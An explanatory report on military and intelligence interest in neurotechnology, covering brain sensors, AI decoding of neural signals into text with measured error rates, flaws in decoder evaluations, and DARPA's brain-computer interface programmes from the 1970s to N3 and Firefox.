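# Military and Security Agency Interest in Neurotechnology and Its Convergence with AI

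## What is neurotechnology, and why do armed forces want it?

Neurotechnology refers to devices and methods that record, interpret or alter activity in the brain, spinal cord and nerves. Most of them came from medicine, which is still their main user. Surgeons implant electrodes to treat Parkinson's disease, and people with paralysis have steered cursors and robotic arms with signals from their brains. Shops now sell headbands that record brain activity to help people meditate or concentrate. Military agencies have paid for part of this research since the late twentieth century, and their interest has grown as artificial intelligence has become better at interpreting neural signals.

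*Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), sorts neurotechnology by function. Sensing means picking up electrical, chemical or metabolic signals from the nervous system. Stimulation means delivering energy to nervous tissue to change what it does. Interfacing means linking the nervous system to an outside machine, usually through a brain-computer interface (BCI), which can read from the brain, write to it, or both. These functions overlap in practice. For example, a BCI that moves a robotic arm needs a sensor to pick up brain signals and a decoder, a statistical model that turns those signals into commands. The decoder cannot recover information that the sensor did not pick up.

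### What the sensors measure

Neurons signal electrically, and instruments can detect that activity either directly or through its effect on the blood supply.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity directly, using electrodes on the scalp to record the voltages that large groups of neurons produce when they fire together. It shows precisely when activity occurs but only roughly where, because the skull weakens and blurs the signal. Blinks and head movements also add voltages to the recording. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the tiny magnetic fields that accompany the same electrical activity. It locates activity better than EEG, but Jain, Raveendran and colleagues note in *Brain-computer interface* (2026), a review for clinicians, that its cost and complex equipment keep it out of wide use.

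The indirect route relies on the fact that busy brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects this change because haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen, behaves differently in a magnetic field after it gives up its oxygen. The subject has to lie in a large scanner, and the blood response peaks three to six seconds after the neurons fire, a delay that a better scanner does not remove. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) tracks the same change using light, which oxygenated and deoxygenated blood absorb differently. A person can wear the equipment while walking, though hair and skin colour affect its accuracy. The light reaches only about 1.5 centimetres deep, according to *Active Rehabilitation Technologies for Post-Stroke Patients*.

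Specialists disagree about how well fNIRS locates brain activity. Jain and colleagues rate it "low", the same as EEG, while *Functional near-infrared spectroscopy*, a 2026 review of its use in neurological disease, rates its localisation as far better. A scale that runs only from low to high may be too coarse to show a real difference between the two techniques. On either view, fNIRS cannot measure activity in the brain's deep structures.

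The remaining sensors go under the skull. Electrocorticography (ECoG) uses a sheet of electrodes on the surface of the brain, and intracortical electrodes penetrate the tissue. Jain and colleagues put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 100 times that of scalp EEG. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) compiles comparable resolution figures, all approximate, for the sensors that stay outside the head.

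| Sensor | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time | Use outside the laboratory | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltage on the scalp | About 10 mm | About 1 ms | Yes, with wireless headsets; movement corrupts the signal | Zhang |
| MEG | Magnetic field outside the head | About 5 mm | About 1 ms | Rarely | Zhang |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen, by its magnetic effect | About 1 mm | About 3 s | No | Zhang |
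| fNIRS | Blood oxygen, by absorbed light | Disputed; outer 1.5 cm only | A reading every 0.1 s, but the blood lags by seconds | Yes | *Active Rehabilitation Technologies for Post-Stroke Patients* |
| ECoG | Voltage on the brain's surface | Roughly 500,000 neurons at once | Milliseconds | Yes, after surgery | Jain and colleagues |
| Intracortical electrodes | Voltage inside brain tissue | A single neuron | Milliseconds | Yes, after surgery, though often with a cable | Jain and colleagues |

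### What precision costs

The sensors that record the best signals also do the most damage to the brain. *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration* (Muirhead, Layard Horsfall and colleagues, 2024) describes four places where surgeons have put recording electrodes in human trials. The deepest is the brain tissue, where the standard device is the Utah array, a four-millimetre square with about 100 needles, each 1.5 millimetres long. Its signal quality starts to decay within months, probably because the array degrades, scar-like tissue grows around it and nearby neurons die. The company Neuralink uses thin, flexible threads that move with the brain, but some of them pulled out of the tissue in its first human patient.

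Sensors placed farther out from the brain tissue are safer but record less detail. A sheet of electrodes laid on the brain's surface leaves the tissue intact but usually requires a large opening in the skull. Electrodes outside the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, carry less risk of infection, but the membrane blurs the signal. A stent threaded through a vein avoids opening the skull, but it carries a risk of clotting, and the vein's location means it mostly detects signals meant for the legs. Functional ultrasound, which tracks blood volume with sound waves, resolves about a tenth of a millimetre. However, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Edelman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) notes that good images still require a window in the skull.

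A person who cannot move or speak may reasonably accept those risks. A healthy soldier would face the same risks for much less benefit. An implant also makes its user dependent on the manufacturer for a long time. UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), a summary of a conference in Geneva, describes how users of the "Second Sight" visual implant were left without support when its maker went bankrupt, and some lost vision. EEG and fNIRS, the two brain sensors with the weakest signals, are therefore probably the only realistic ones for healthy troops in the next few years.

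### Active and passive interfaces

BCIs also differ in what the user has to do. With an active BCI, the user deliberately sends commands. Muirhead and colleagues describe an early case from the BrainGate trial. Surgeons placed a Utah array in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand, and the participant imagined following a cursor that a technician was moving. Some neurons fired faster when the cursor went up, and others when it went down. The researchers used those differences to build a rule that converted firing rates into cursor movement, and the participant then steered the cursor by imagining the motion. The researchers had to rebuild the rule at every session because the link between a neuron and a direction drifts over time.

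A passive BCI infers the user's state, such as workload or fatigue, without the user giving any command. *Visualization and workload with implicit fNIRS-based BCI* compares this to a screen that adjusts its brightness to the light in the room. In *Enhancing learning experiences*, Beauchemin, Charland and colleagues (2024) built an EEG-based version that changes the pace of a lesson in real time according to the learner's mental load.

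Some systems fall between the two. The brain produces a small voltage, the P300, about 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare or unexpected. A spelling device can flash letters at random and detect the P300 that follows the letter the user wants. The device works as an active BCI because the user chooses the letter. But the P300 is involuntary, so it also interests people who want to know what someone has recognised.

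Active and passive BCIs have different weaknesses. An active BCI often works less well than the alternatives available to its user. *Assistive Technologies for Individuals with a Disability from a Neurological Condition* cites a comparison among people with severe motor impairment in which eye-tracking beat a P300 device on both speed and ease of use. Slowness matters less for a passive BCI, because nobody is waiting for it to respond, but it is hard to establish what the device has measured. Ronca, Longo and colleagues (2026), in *Passive brain-computer interfaces*, warn that EEG varies between people and over time, and that many experiments confound the mental state with the task. For example, if volunteers do hard sums in the "stress" condition and rest in the other, a decoder may learn to recognise arithmetic instead of stress.

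Cognitive biometrics are body signals that can be used to guess at a person's mental state. They include eye movement and heart rate as well as brain signals, and cameras and smartwatches already collect some of them. An agency that wants to know whether a pilot is tired may therefore not need a brain sensor, and one that adds EEG has to show that it improves on what cheaper sensors provide.

### Changing the brain's activity

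Neuromodulation alters activity in the nervous system. Deep brain stimulation uses implanted electrodes, while transcranial methods send current, magnetic pulses or ultrasound through the skull. Optogenetics uses light, but it works only on cells that scientists have genetically modified beforehand, so it is far from military use. Mantellassi and Madziwa also count drugs and vagus nerve stimulation as neuromodulation. Armed forces hope that a mild, wearable version could sharpen alertness or memory and shorten training.

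The long-term effects on healthy people are unclear. Zhang describes a 2025 preprint by Brna and colleagues, who gave squirrel monkeys repeated sessions of high-frequency ultrasound and found degenerating neurons, at exposures that an expert consensus had treated as posing no significant risk. The study used only four monkeys, and the sessions lasted up to about 90 minutes, but a training programme might also use repeated long sessions.

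### Why armed forces and security agencies are interested

The Mantellassi and Madziwa primer includes a table of potential military applications, ranging from battlefield control to interrogation. Armed forces have several distinct motives for wanting these applications, and evidence that supports one motive may not be relevant to the others.

Treating the wounded is the oldest and least contentious reason armed forces want neurotechnology. Soldiers lose limbs and suffer paralysis, brain injury and post-traumatic stress, and neurotechnology offers some help with each. UNIDIR notes that military research has often begun with treatment, partly because ethical rules make it easier to justify. But a device that restores attention after an injury might also improve it in a healthy person. A medical label on a defence grant is therefore weak evidence of whether the resulting technology will be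 used for treatment or enhancement.

A more recent motive is to help people keep up with machines. Drones, sensors and AI systems produce more data than a soldier can follow and act faster than a soldier can respond, and some strategists now describe the human as the least efficient part of the system. BCIs are meant to provide a faster connection between the two, and Mantellassi and Madziwa rate the control of uncrewed vehicles among their most probable military uses. But a direct link to the brain would save little time if most of the delay comes from human judgement rather than from using hands and screens. Mantellassi and Madziwa also worry that a faster connection would leave less time for thought and give algorithms more influence over decisions.

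Commanders also want to know the condition of their own people. The table includes continuous monitoring for strain, with warnings before performance drops, and brain scans to select recruits and assign them to roles. Mantellassi and Madziwa concede that neuroimaging is too expensive and too hard to carry to be of much operational use today. Yet they also write that fMRI can identify quick learners and people who tolerate lost sleep. The only reference in that entry is a 2009 US National Research Council report on opportunities for the Army, which is thin support for a personnel policy.

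Intelligence services want neurotechnology to obtain information that people do not volunteer. The table lists lie detection by fMRI, BCIs that would help analysts get through surveillance data faster, and techniques to strengthen or erase a source's memories. UNIDIR adds "brain prints", patterns of brain activity that could serve as a password for classified material.

Influencing an opponent covers two different ideas. The first is that recordings from consumer devices could reveal when a person is most open to persuasion, so that propaganda could be sent then. The second is cognitive warfare, meaning efforts to shape or degrade how opponents think and decide. Here planners draw on research into bias and perception, and no device is needed. UNIDIR counts this as neurotechnology because it defines the term as the practical application of neuroscience. That definition is too broad, because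 it would include a leaflet written with confirmation bias in mind.

The last motive is fear of a rival's lead. Unlike the others, it does not require the technology to work. A government that believes an adversary is developing brain weapons may start its own programme as a precaution, and the adversary may then see that programme as confirmation of its own fears. Mantellassi and Madziwa warn of an "enhancement race" in which states drop safeguards to keep up.

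### How far military use has come

Mantellassi and Madziwa judge that military neurotechnology is "still in its very early stages", less advanced than civilian neurotechnology and mostly in the laboratories of a few countries. The table lists possibilities, some far more plausible than others. They consider a commander's remote control of a soldier's behaviour through a BCI among the more speculative. They expect the control of drone swarms "in the near future", but their source for that forecast is a 2021 book chapter.

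Five months after the primer, UNIDIR's conference summary reached a similar conclusion, describing experiments and limited testing but little sign of operational deployment. According to the summary, the first realistic uses are likely to be in rehabilitation, recruitment and training, where conditions are controlled, and special operations forces would probably lead any move into the field. Both assessments rely on open literature and experts' public statements, so they could have missed a successful secret programme.

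### Why "brain hacking" and "neuroweapon" are poor terms

Two popular expressions blur these distinctions. One is "brain hacking", which Mantellassi and Madziwa decline to use because writers apply it to at least three things. The first is a cyberattack on a BCI, which is a fairly traditional hack of a connected device rather than of the brain. The second is manipulating how a person thinks or behaves. The third is self-improvement, or any deliberate change to brain function, which would include all treatment with brain stimulators.

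"Neuroweapon" has a similar fault because it can refer to any hostile use of neuroscience. An incapacitating drug and an implant that steers a drone could both qualify, although they have almost nothing in common as technologies or as threats. The primer favors naming the particular capability and the particular risk. UNIDIR's 2026 summary still uses the word, but puts it in quotation marks.

UNIDIR wrote of data breaches and the hacking of neural interfaces. Small Wars Journal's *Neurotechnology and the Transformation of War's Human Domain* (2026), which condensed the UNIDIR document for a military readership, warned of "neural system exploitation or 'brain hacking'". Readers cannot tell from this loose wording whether the danger is a stolen recording, a jammed drone or an altered mind.

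## How does AI turn brain signals into information, and how well does it work?

Researchers train a decoder by recording a person's brain activity while the person performs a known task, such as trying to say a sentence shown on a screen. The decoder, a neural network, learns which patterns of activity go with which sounds, letters or words. Most of the best-measured results concern language, because researchers can compare the output with the correct text word by word.

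### From voltage to text

Decoding starts with cleaning the recording and reducing the amount of data. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) sampled the voltage at electrodes in people's motor cortex 30,000 times a second. Their software filtered out slow changes and subtracted interference that the electrodes shared. It then kept two numbers for every 10 or 20 milliseconds: the power of the signal and how often the voltage crossed a threshold, a rough measure of how often nearby neurons fired.

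Signals recorded from outside the head need more cleaning. In *MegNIST, A Benchmark for Non-Invasive Inner Speech Decoding*, Kwon, Somaiya and colleagues (2026) corrected MEG recordings for head movement and outside magnetic fields, filled in faulty channels using data from neighbouring ones, and removed 50-hertz interference from the mains supply. They also put electrodes around the volunteer's eyes and, in some runs, on his jaw, to detect muscle activity that could be mistaken for brain activity.

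The next step is to find the features that carry information. Kunz and colleagues chose theirs by hand, but a network can also learn its own. Brain2Qwerty, a typing decoder from Meta, takes half-second stretches of EEG or MEG, and its first layers learn which patterns matter. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues compared it with EEGNet, an older and simpler network, in *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025). Brain2Qwerty cut character errors by more than half with MEG, but by only about an eighth with EEG. This suggests that better AI helps most where the sensor has captured a good signal.

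Training a decoder also requires labels, which record what the person was doing. A healthy typist's keystrokes provide exact labels. Attempted speech by a paralysed person leaves no such record, so researchers display a sentence and assume that the person tried to say it. Free thought has no labels, so a decoder for it is hard to train and almost as hard to evaluate.

Once trained, the network outputs probabilities rather than words. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a speech implant in which the network estimates the probability of each English speech sound every 80 milliseconds. A language model then finds the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000.

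### What the language model contributes

Bayes' rule describes how the two sources of information combine:

P(text | signal) ∝ P(signal | text) × P(text)

The left side is the probability that the person meant a particular text, given the recording. P(signal | text), which comes from the brain data, measures how well the recording fits that text. P(text), which comes from the language model, is how likely the text is without the recording. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to one.

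Suppose a decoder has to choose between "wire" and "fire". The recording fits "wire" slightly better, by 0.4 to 0.3. But the language model gives "fire" a probability of 0.05 in this context, ten times the 0.005 it gives "wire". Multiplying gives 0.4 × 0.005 = 0.002 for "wire" and 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 for "fire". The decoder therefore outputs "fire", which has a probability of 0.015 / (0.002 + 0.015), or about 88%. On the brain evidence alone, "wire" would have been more likely, at 57%. For "wire" to be chosen in this context, the recording would have to fit it more than ten times as well as "fire".

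If the language model outputs "fire", it has corrected a noisy signal if the person meant that word, but has made a confident, fluent mistake if the person meant "wire". A better language model can make the output more fluent in either case without any more evidence from the brain.

Working systems usually add the logarithms of probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, and they put a weight on the language model. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) defines a sentence's score as a neural score plus λ times the language model's log-probability. With a larger λ, the output more often follows the language model when it conflicts with the neural score.

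This correction is valuable when the brain signal is good. *Jev Matches 7B Language Models for Speech-Neuroprosthesis Rescoring* (2026) used public recordings from one implant user and kept the decoder's 100 best guesses for each sentence. The correct sentence was among them 89% of the time, so a language model often only had to pick it out. But the choice still has to depend partly on the brain signal. In *Decoding the decoder* (2026), reranking the candidates cut the share of wrong words from 25.6% to 19.4%, but ranking them by the language model alone was not enough. *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity* (Khanday, 2026) used no external language model and got 23.8% of characters wrong, mostly through misplaced word boundaries.

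Lévy and colleagues show Brain2Qwerty's output at each stage. One volunteer was typing "el beneficio supera los riesgos", Spanish for "the benefit outweighs the risks". The first stage produced "el gefedisio suiera noa riestii" and the second "el geneficon cupera los riesgoo". The language model then recovered the sentence exactly and corrected two letters that the volunteer had mistyped. With EEG, the same process turned a sentence about "la presencia de los tipos" into "la declarada de los celos eran a los actos", which keeps the short function words but loses the meaning.

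An intelligence analyst who saw only the final text could not tell which words came from the brain and which came from the language model. The problem probably gets worse as decoders target meaning instead of sounds. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Neurons to Conversation* that such high-level targets may let the language model outweigh the neural evidence.

### What implants can decode

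Researchers usually score a decoder by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text. The character error rate does the same for letters. These scores are comparable only when the tasks are similar. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a text output may be an exact transcript, a reconstruction of the meaning or a choice from a list of candidates, and that a decoder can choose well from a list without being able to produce an exact transcript.

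The best transcripts come from implants. Card and colleagues followed a man who was paralysed and could not speak intelligibly because of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). He had 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, communicating almost two million words at an average of 56 words a minute. When he copied sentences from a screen, the latest decoder got 99.2% of words right, an error rate of 0.8%. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) puts the error rate in early tests with the same vocabulary at 9.8%.

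His results were worse in everyday use. He rated 53.3% of his sentences as completely correct at first, corrected another 12.9% himself and called 26.1% mostly correct. Those ratings were strict, and he often ran several sentences together, which made mistakes more likely. Still, the ratings are a better guide to ordinary use than the copying test. He reached about 50 words a minute by mouthing words silently, but his accuracy in the copying test fell to 96.5%.

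Other implants decode hand movements. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), two paralysed people attempted the finger movements of typing. The better of the two reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that announced the result.

All these users were trying to speak or move. Inner speech, the silent voice in the head, is more relevant to fears about mind-reading. Kunz and colleagues found that it produces a weaker version of the neural pattern for attempted speech, in the same places. When three participants imagined saying sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, a decoder transcribed them in real time with word error rates of 14%, 24% and 33%. Error rates for the two who also tried the 125,000-word vocabulary ranged from 26% to 54%.

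Because those participants were cooperating, the researchers also looked for inner speech they had not asked for. When two participants counted coloured shapes, the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as the counting went on. The decoder produced more words when the researchers asked participants to think about something verbal, such as a favourite film quote, than when they asked them to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. The study therefore supports the claim that an implant can pick up traces of private verbal thought, but not that it can transcribe a train of thought.

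Kunz and colleagues also tested two safeguards. In an offline test, they trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat inner speech as silence. For an inner-speech decoder, they added a keyword that the user had to think before decoding started, and the system handled the keyword correctly 98.75% of the time with one participant. Both safeguards protect users from accidental leaks, but they would not stop someone who controls the decoder from removing them.

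### What sensors outside the head can decode

*Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) shaped the debate about decoding without surgery. Three people each spent about 16 hours in an fMRI scanner listening to stories. Because blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, each scan mixes the effects of many words. The researchers therefore used a language model to generate possible continuations and a second model to predict the brain response to each one. The system kept the continuations whose predicted responses best matched the scan. The output captured the gist but seldom the exact words.

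The method also partly worked without sound. NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* reports that the researchers could tell which of five short stories a participant was imagining, and that the decoder produced rough descriptions of silent films. But the participants had to cooperate. A decoder trained on other people's brains performed barely above chance, and participants could defeat one trained on their own by counting in sevens, naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

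A follow-up weakened one of those protections. Tang and Huth (2025), in *Semantic language decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, trained decoders on a few well-studied people, then transferred the decoders to new participants by matching the two groups' brain responses to the same stories or silent films. Each new participant needed roughly an hour of scanning instead of many hours. New participants still had to lie in a scanner without moving and pay attention, and the follow-up did not remove the option of thinking about something else.

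Brain2Qwerty is designed to produce exact text. In the first version, volunteers memorised short Spanish sentences and typed them without seeing the result. The average character error rate was 32% with MEG and 67% with EEG. The Decoder, a news site, reports slightly lower error rates of 29% and 65% for the version later published in *Nature Neuroscience*. Mistakes tended to fall on keys close to the right one, so the system was mostly decoding finger control rather than language itself.

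In June 2026 Meta announced a successor, Brain2Qwerty v2. *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports an average word error rate of 39% with MEG. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports 78% of words correct for the best participant and compares the average participant's result with 8% of words correct for other non-invasive methods. Brain2Qwerty v2 used far more data per person than the first version and replaced a simple letter-based language model with a large language model tuned on brain recordings. The headline figures do not show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

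Accuracy rose log-linearly with the amount of data, so each doubling added about the same improvement. Meta presents this as a way to close the gap with implants, but each further improvement of that size requires twice as much scanner time as the last. The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) adds that the scanner fills a room, that the intended users cannot type, and that the system cannot work in real time. The last point conflicts with Meta's description of the system as "capable of real-time sentence decoding".

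Inner speech is harder still to decode. Kwon and colleagues had one man imagine saying a digit from zero to nine in each of 12,000 trials. Their baseline decoder identified 22.6% of the digits, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The digit was on the screen while he imagined saying it, so it is unclear how much of that result came from seeing it.

| Study | Sensor and task | People | Training data | Error |
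|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card and colleagues | Implant, attempted speech | 1 | Continuous recalibration over 19 months of home use | 0.8% of words in a copying test |
| Jude and colleagues | Implant, attempted typing | 2 | As few as 30 sentences to calibrate | 1.6% of words at best |
| Kunz and colleagues | Implant, inner speech | 3 | Up to 1 hour of inner speech, plus earlier attempted speech | 14–33% of words (50-word vocabulary) |
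| Lévy and colleagues | MEG, typing | 20 | About 250 sentences each | 32% of characters |
| Lévy and colleagues | EEG, typing | 20 | About 200 sentences each | 67% of characters |
| Brain2Qwerty v2 | MEG, typing | 9 | 10 hours each | 39% of words |
| Kwon and colleagues | MEG, imagined digits | 1 | 10,000 trials | 77% of digits (90% by guessing) |

### Decoders that did not need the brain

Many non-invasive experiments have people listen to speech, because researchers then know exactly which words each person heard and when. In autumn 2026 two teams found that some of the most impressive results in this area needed almost no brain data.

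The flaw is in how researchers divide the recording. A method that d'Ascoli and colleagues introduced in 2025 takes a three-second window starting at each word and feeds all the windows in a sentence to one network. Most words last much less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap. The amount of overlap shows the time between the start of one word and the start of the next, which roughly indicates how long the first word is. When that time is short, the network can rule out long words regardless of brain activity.

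Jayalath and Parker Jones tested this by replacing the MEG recording with a synthetic signal. The network picked the right word out of 50 in 22.0% of cases, against 22.3% with the real recording. When it had to decode each real window separately, without the timing clue, accuracy fell to 9.5%. *Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with random noise, along with two further leaks. The number of windows revealed the number of words in a sentence, and the way the network marked positions could reveal the sentence's length. In one test, the error rate for speech sounds was 24% with noise and 36% with brain recordings.

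The teams got different results after removing the leaks. Jayalath and Parker Jones got better sentences from the separate-window decoder. By averaging five recordings of each word and adding a language model, they reached a word error rate of 36.6% on a 92-word vocabulary. With a single recording, the rate was 65.6%. In both cases, the system was given each word's start time. Zhang, Li and colleagues also removed this timing information, since a real user's words do not come with timestamps. Brain recordings then gave measurably better results than noise in only one of three datasets for single words, and did not consistently do so for sentences. The second test is closer to what an intelligence service would face, because an unwilling subject would not supply timestamps or five recordings of each word.

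The first version of Brain2Qwerty also used known keystroke times, so it may have had the same flaw. Lévy and colleagues' results suggest that timing was not the main source of its accuracy. Its wrong guesses tended to fall on neighbouring keys, which points to signals from the motor cortex. It also did far better with MEG than with EEG, although keystroke timing would have helped both about equally. A defence buyer should still ask any vendor how well its decoder performs on noise.

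### Pooling EEG from many people

EEG is the most practical sensor for troops, but labelled EEG recordings are scarce. Researchers are trying to get around this with foundation models, which first train on large pools of unlabelled recordings from many people, often by filling in parts of the recordings that have been hidden. Researchers then adapt the model to a particular task with a smaller labelled set.

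*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) independently compared 30 foundation models with 25 conventional ones on 57 tasks, excluding cases in which a model had already seen the test data. The foundation models did better on most tasks. More pretraining data improved the results, but larger models were not consistently better, so EEG models have not yet matched the pattern of language models, which have improved with both size and data.

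Smaller tests are less favourable to foundation models. *EEG-FM-Audit* (Wang, Yang and Coyle, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair because researchers had not tuned the conventional models properly. After careful tuning, some small models matched or beat the four foundation models tested. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 11 diagnostic tasks including epilepsy and mild brain injury, simpler models often remained competitive, particularly when the new data differed from the training data. Soldiers in the field would differ a great deal from the patients and volunteers in public datasets.

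Benchmark results also differ on when pretraining helps. Wang and colleagues found it indispensable when labelled data were scarce, while Chen and colleagues saw larger and steadier gains as labelled data increased. This matters to armed forces because they would have few labelled recordings for a new military task. A model can also top a ranking and still be too inaccurate to use. Lévy and colleagues cite a public EEG benchmark on which accuracy in distinguishing four imagined movements was 43.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing.

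### Why decoders fail on new people, new days and moving heads

People's brains differ in shape and in where they carry out a given function, and surgeons cannot place electrodes in exactly the same spot twice. Kunz and colleagues found that electrodes in brain area 55b picked up inner speech in one man but nothing useful in another. Spalding, Duraivel and colleagues (2026) write in *Shared latent representations of speech production for cross-patient speech decoding* that speech interfaces still need large amounts of data from each patient, and that differences between patients have made pooling difficult. Kwon and colleagues cite evidence that more data from one person helps more than the same amount spread over many people. An army would therefore need hours of calibration for every soldier.

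A working decoder may also fail within days, because implants degrade and neural activity drifts. Khanday traced most of the variation in his decoder's performance to signal loss between sessions. Card and colleagues corrected for drift by continuously recalibrating the decoder in the background, which worked for nearly two years. That approach requires a user who produces thousands of sentences and is willing to correct mistakes.

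Movement adds noise and can also make a decoder look better than it is. If people clench their jaws whenever a task gets hard, the decoder may be detecting jaw movement rather than brain activity. Kwon and colleagues avoided spoken words because of such artefacts, and their volunteer sat as still as he could in a magnetically shielded room. The language results above are weak evidence of how well decoding would work on a soldier who is running or talking on a radio.

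### Would brain data make AI itself better?

So far, AI has helped brain research rather than the reverse. Large language models supply knowledge that the recordings lack, and Meta used AI agents to improve the code of Brain2Qwerty v2. Some American officials expect brain data to improve AI too. *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), lists training "the next-generation of artificial intelligence (AI) models with brain data" among the main uses of BCIs and treats China's access to such data as a strategic danger. The paper gives no source for the claim about AI and states that its contents are not necessarily the commission's official position.

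One reading of the claim is that more brain data would produce better brain decoders. The scaling results from Meta and from Chen and colleagues support this, and that link gives governments a reason to care who collects neural data.

The other is that brain data would improve AI in general, but the evidence for this is thin. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) trained existing speech models further on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories, and the models did better on a range of language tasks. This gives the idea some support, but falls well short of showing that brain data would improve the largest models, which already train on trillions of words. The 90 hours of scanning behind Brain2Qwerty v2 yielded only 22,000 sentences. For brain data to matter at that scale, each recording would have to contain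 something useful that a model cannot learn more easily from text, sound or video, and the NSCEB paper does not identify what that would be.

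## What has the United States funded, and what did it get?

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US armed forces, has paid for work on brain-computer interfaces since the 1970s. It helped fund the development of implants that let paralysed people move robotic arms. For the past decade it has also tried to develop devices for healthy troops that perform similarly without surgery, but no team has publicly shown one.

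### From the first interfaces to implants

In the early 1970s Jacques Vidal, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), set out to control a computer with EEG. The National Science Foundation funded the work first, and DARPA followed with a contract. Vidal introduced the term "brain-computer interface" in a 1973 paper, and by 1977 volunteers could steer an object through a maze on a screen by looking at different points around a flashing pattern. Where they looked changed the response in the visual part of the brain, so the computer was in effect detecting their gaze, which an eye-tracker can now do without touching the head.

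DARPA's larger investments came after 2000 and relied on surgery. Revolutionizing Prosthetics, which began in 2006 as soldiers were losing limbs in Iraq and Afghanistan, paid for better artificial arms and ways to control them. *Optical Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Development*, an article from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), describes patients who controlled and felt a prosthetic arm and hand, and flew a simulated aircraft. All of this required electrodes that penetrated the brain. The programme's best-known product, an arm that US regulators cleared for sale in 2014, needs no brain implant. Its users control it with muscle signals and foot movements.

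Two DARPA programmes that started in 2013 targeted mood and memory rather than movement. SUBNETS aimed to treat depression and other psychiatric illness with implants that stimulate the brain in response to its activity. Restoring Active Memory aimed to help people with brain injuries form and recall memories, and its researchers ran their tests mainly on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. DARPA's announcement *Six Paths to the Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces* (2019) lists relief of depression and better memory among the agency's achievements, but does not give the number of patients or the size of the effects.

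DARPA's Targeted Neuroplasticity Training programme, which made its awards in 2017, aimed to shorten healthy people's training in skills such as foreign languages and marksmanship. Researchers stimulated nerves outside the brain, such as the vagus nerve in the neck, hoping to make the brain release chemicals that help it learn. No armed service has publicly adopted a training device from the programme.

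DARPA also tried to increase the number of neurons an implant can reach. *DARPA Is Spending $65 Million to Fund Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Mukherjee, 2017) reported that the Neural Engineering System Design (NESD) program would fund five research institutions and one company, Paradromics. The goal was two-way communication with more than a million neurons at once, mainly to restore sight, hearing and speech. The speech implant that Card and colleagues tested, one of the best in use, has 256 electrodes. An electrode can pick up several neurons, but the total is still far below a million.

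The table lists the main programmes. Figures marked "up to" are ceilings DARPA announced, and a dash means there is no agreed public total.

| Programme | Dates | Budget | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA brain-computer research | 1970s | – | Control a computer with EEG | Volunteers steered through an on-screen maze |
| Revolutionizing Prosthetics | From 2006 | – | Artificial arms with natural control | Brain control and touch in a few implanted patients; an arm on sale without a brain interface |
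| SUBNETS | From 2013 | Up to $56 million for two lead institutions | Treat psychiatric illness with responsive implants | Relief for some patients, by DARPA's account |
| Restoring Active Memory | From 2013 | Up to $37.5 million for two lead universities | Restore memory after brain injury | Better recall in patients with implants, by DARPA's account |
| Targeted Neuroplasticity Training | From 2017 | – | Faster learning in healthy people | No device publicly in service |
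| NESD | From 2017 | $65 million | Two-way link with a million neurons | No million-neuron interface in people; one awardee now developing a speech implant |
| Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) | 2019 to about 2023 | $37.5 million for two of six teams; DARPA withheld the total | Read from and write to the brain without surgery | Partial results in animals; no public demonstration of the full target |
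| Firefox | Announced 2026 | Not announced | Record many points in the brain with light | No awards announced |

### N3 and its target

Implants are of little use to a military that will not operate on healthy soldiers, so DARPA (2014) asked researchers for "radically new ideas" that went beyond EEG, fNIRS, fMRI and MEG. Researchers could propose detecting neural firing through any physical signal, including mechanical, thermal and optical ones. Their methods could involve swallowing or injecting something, but not major neurosurgery.

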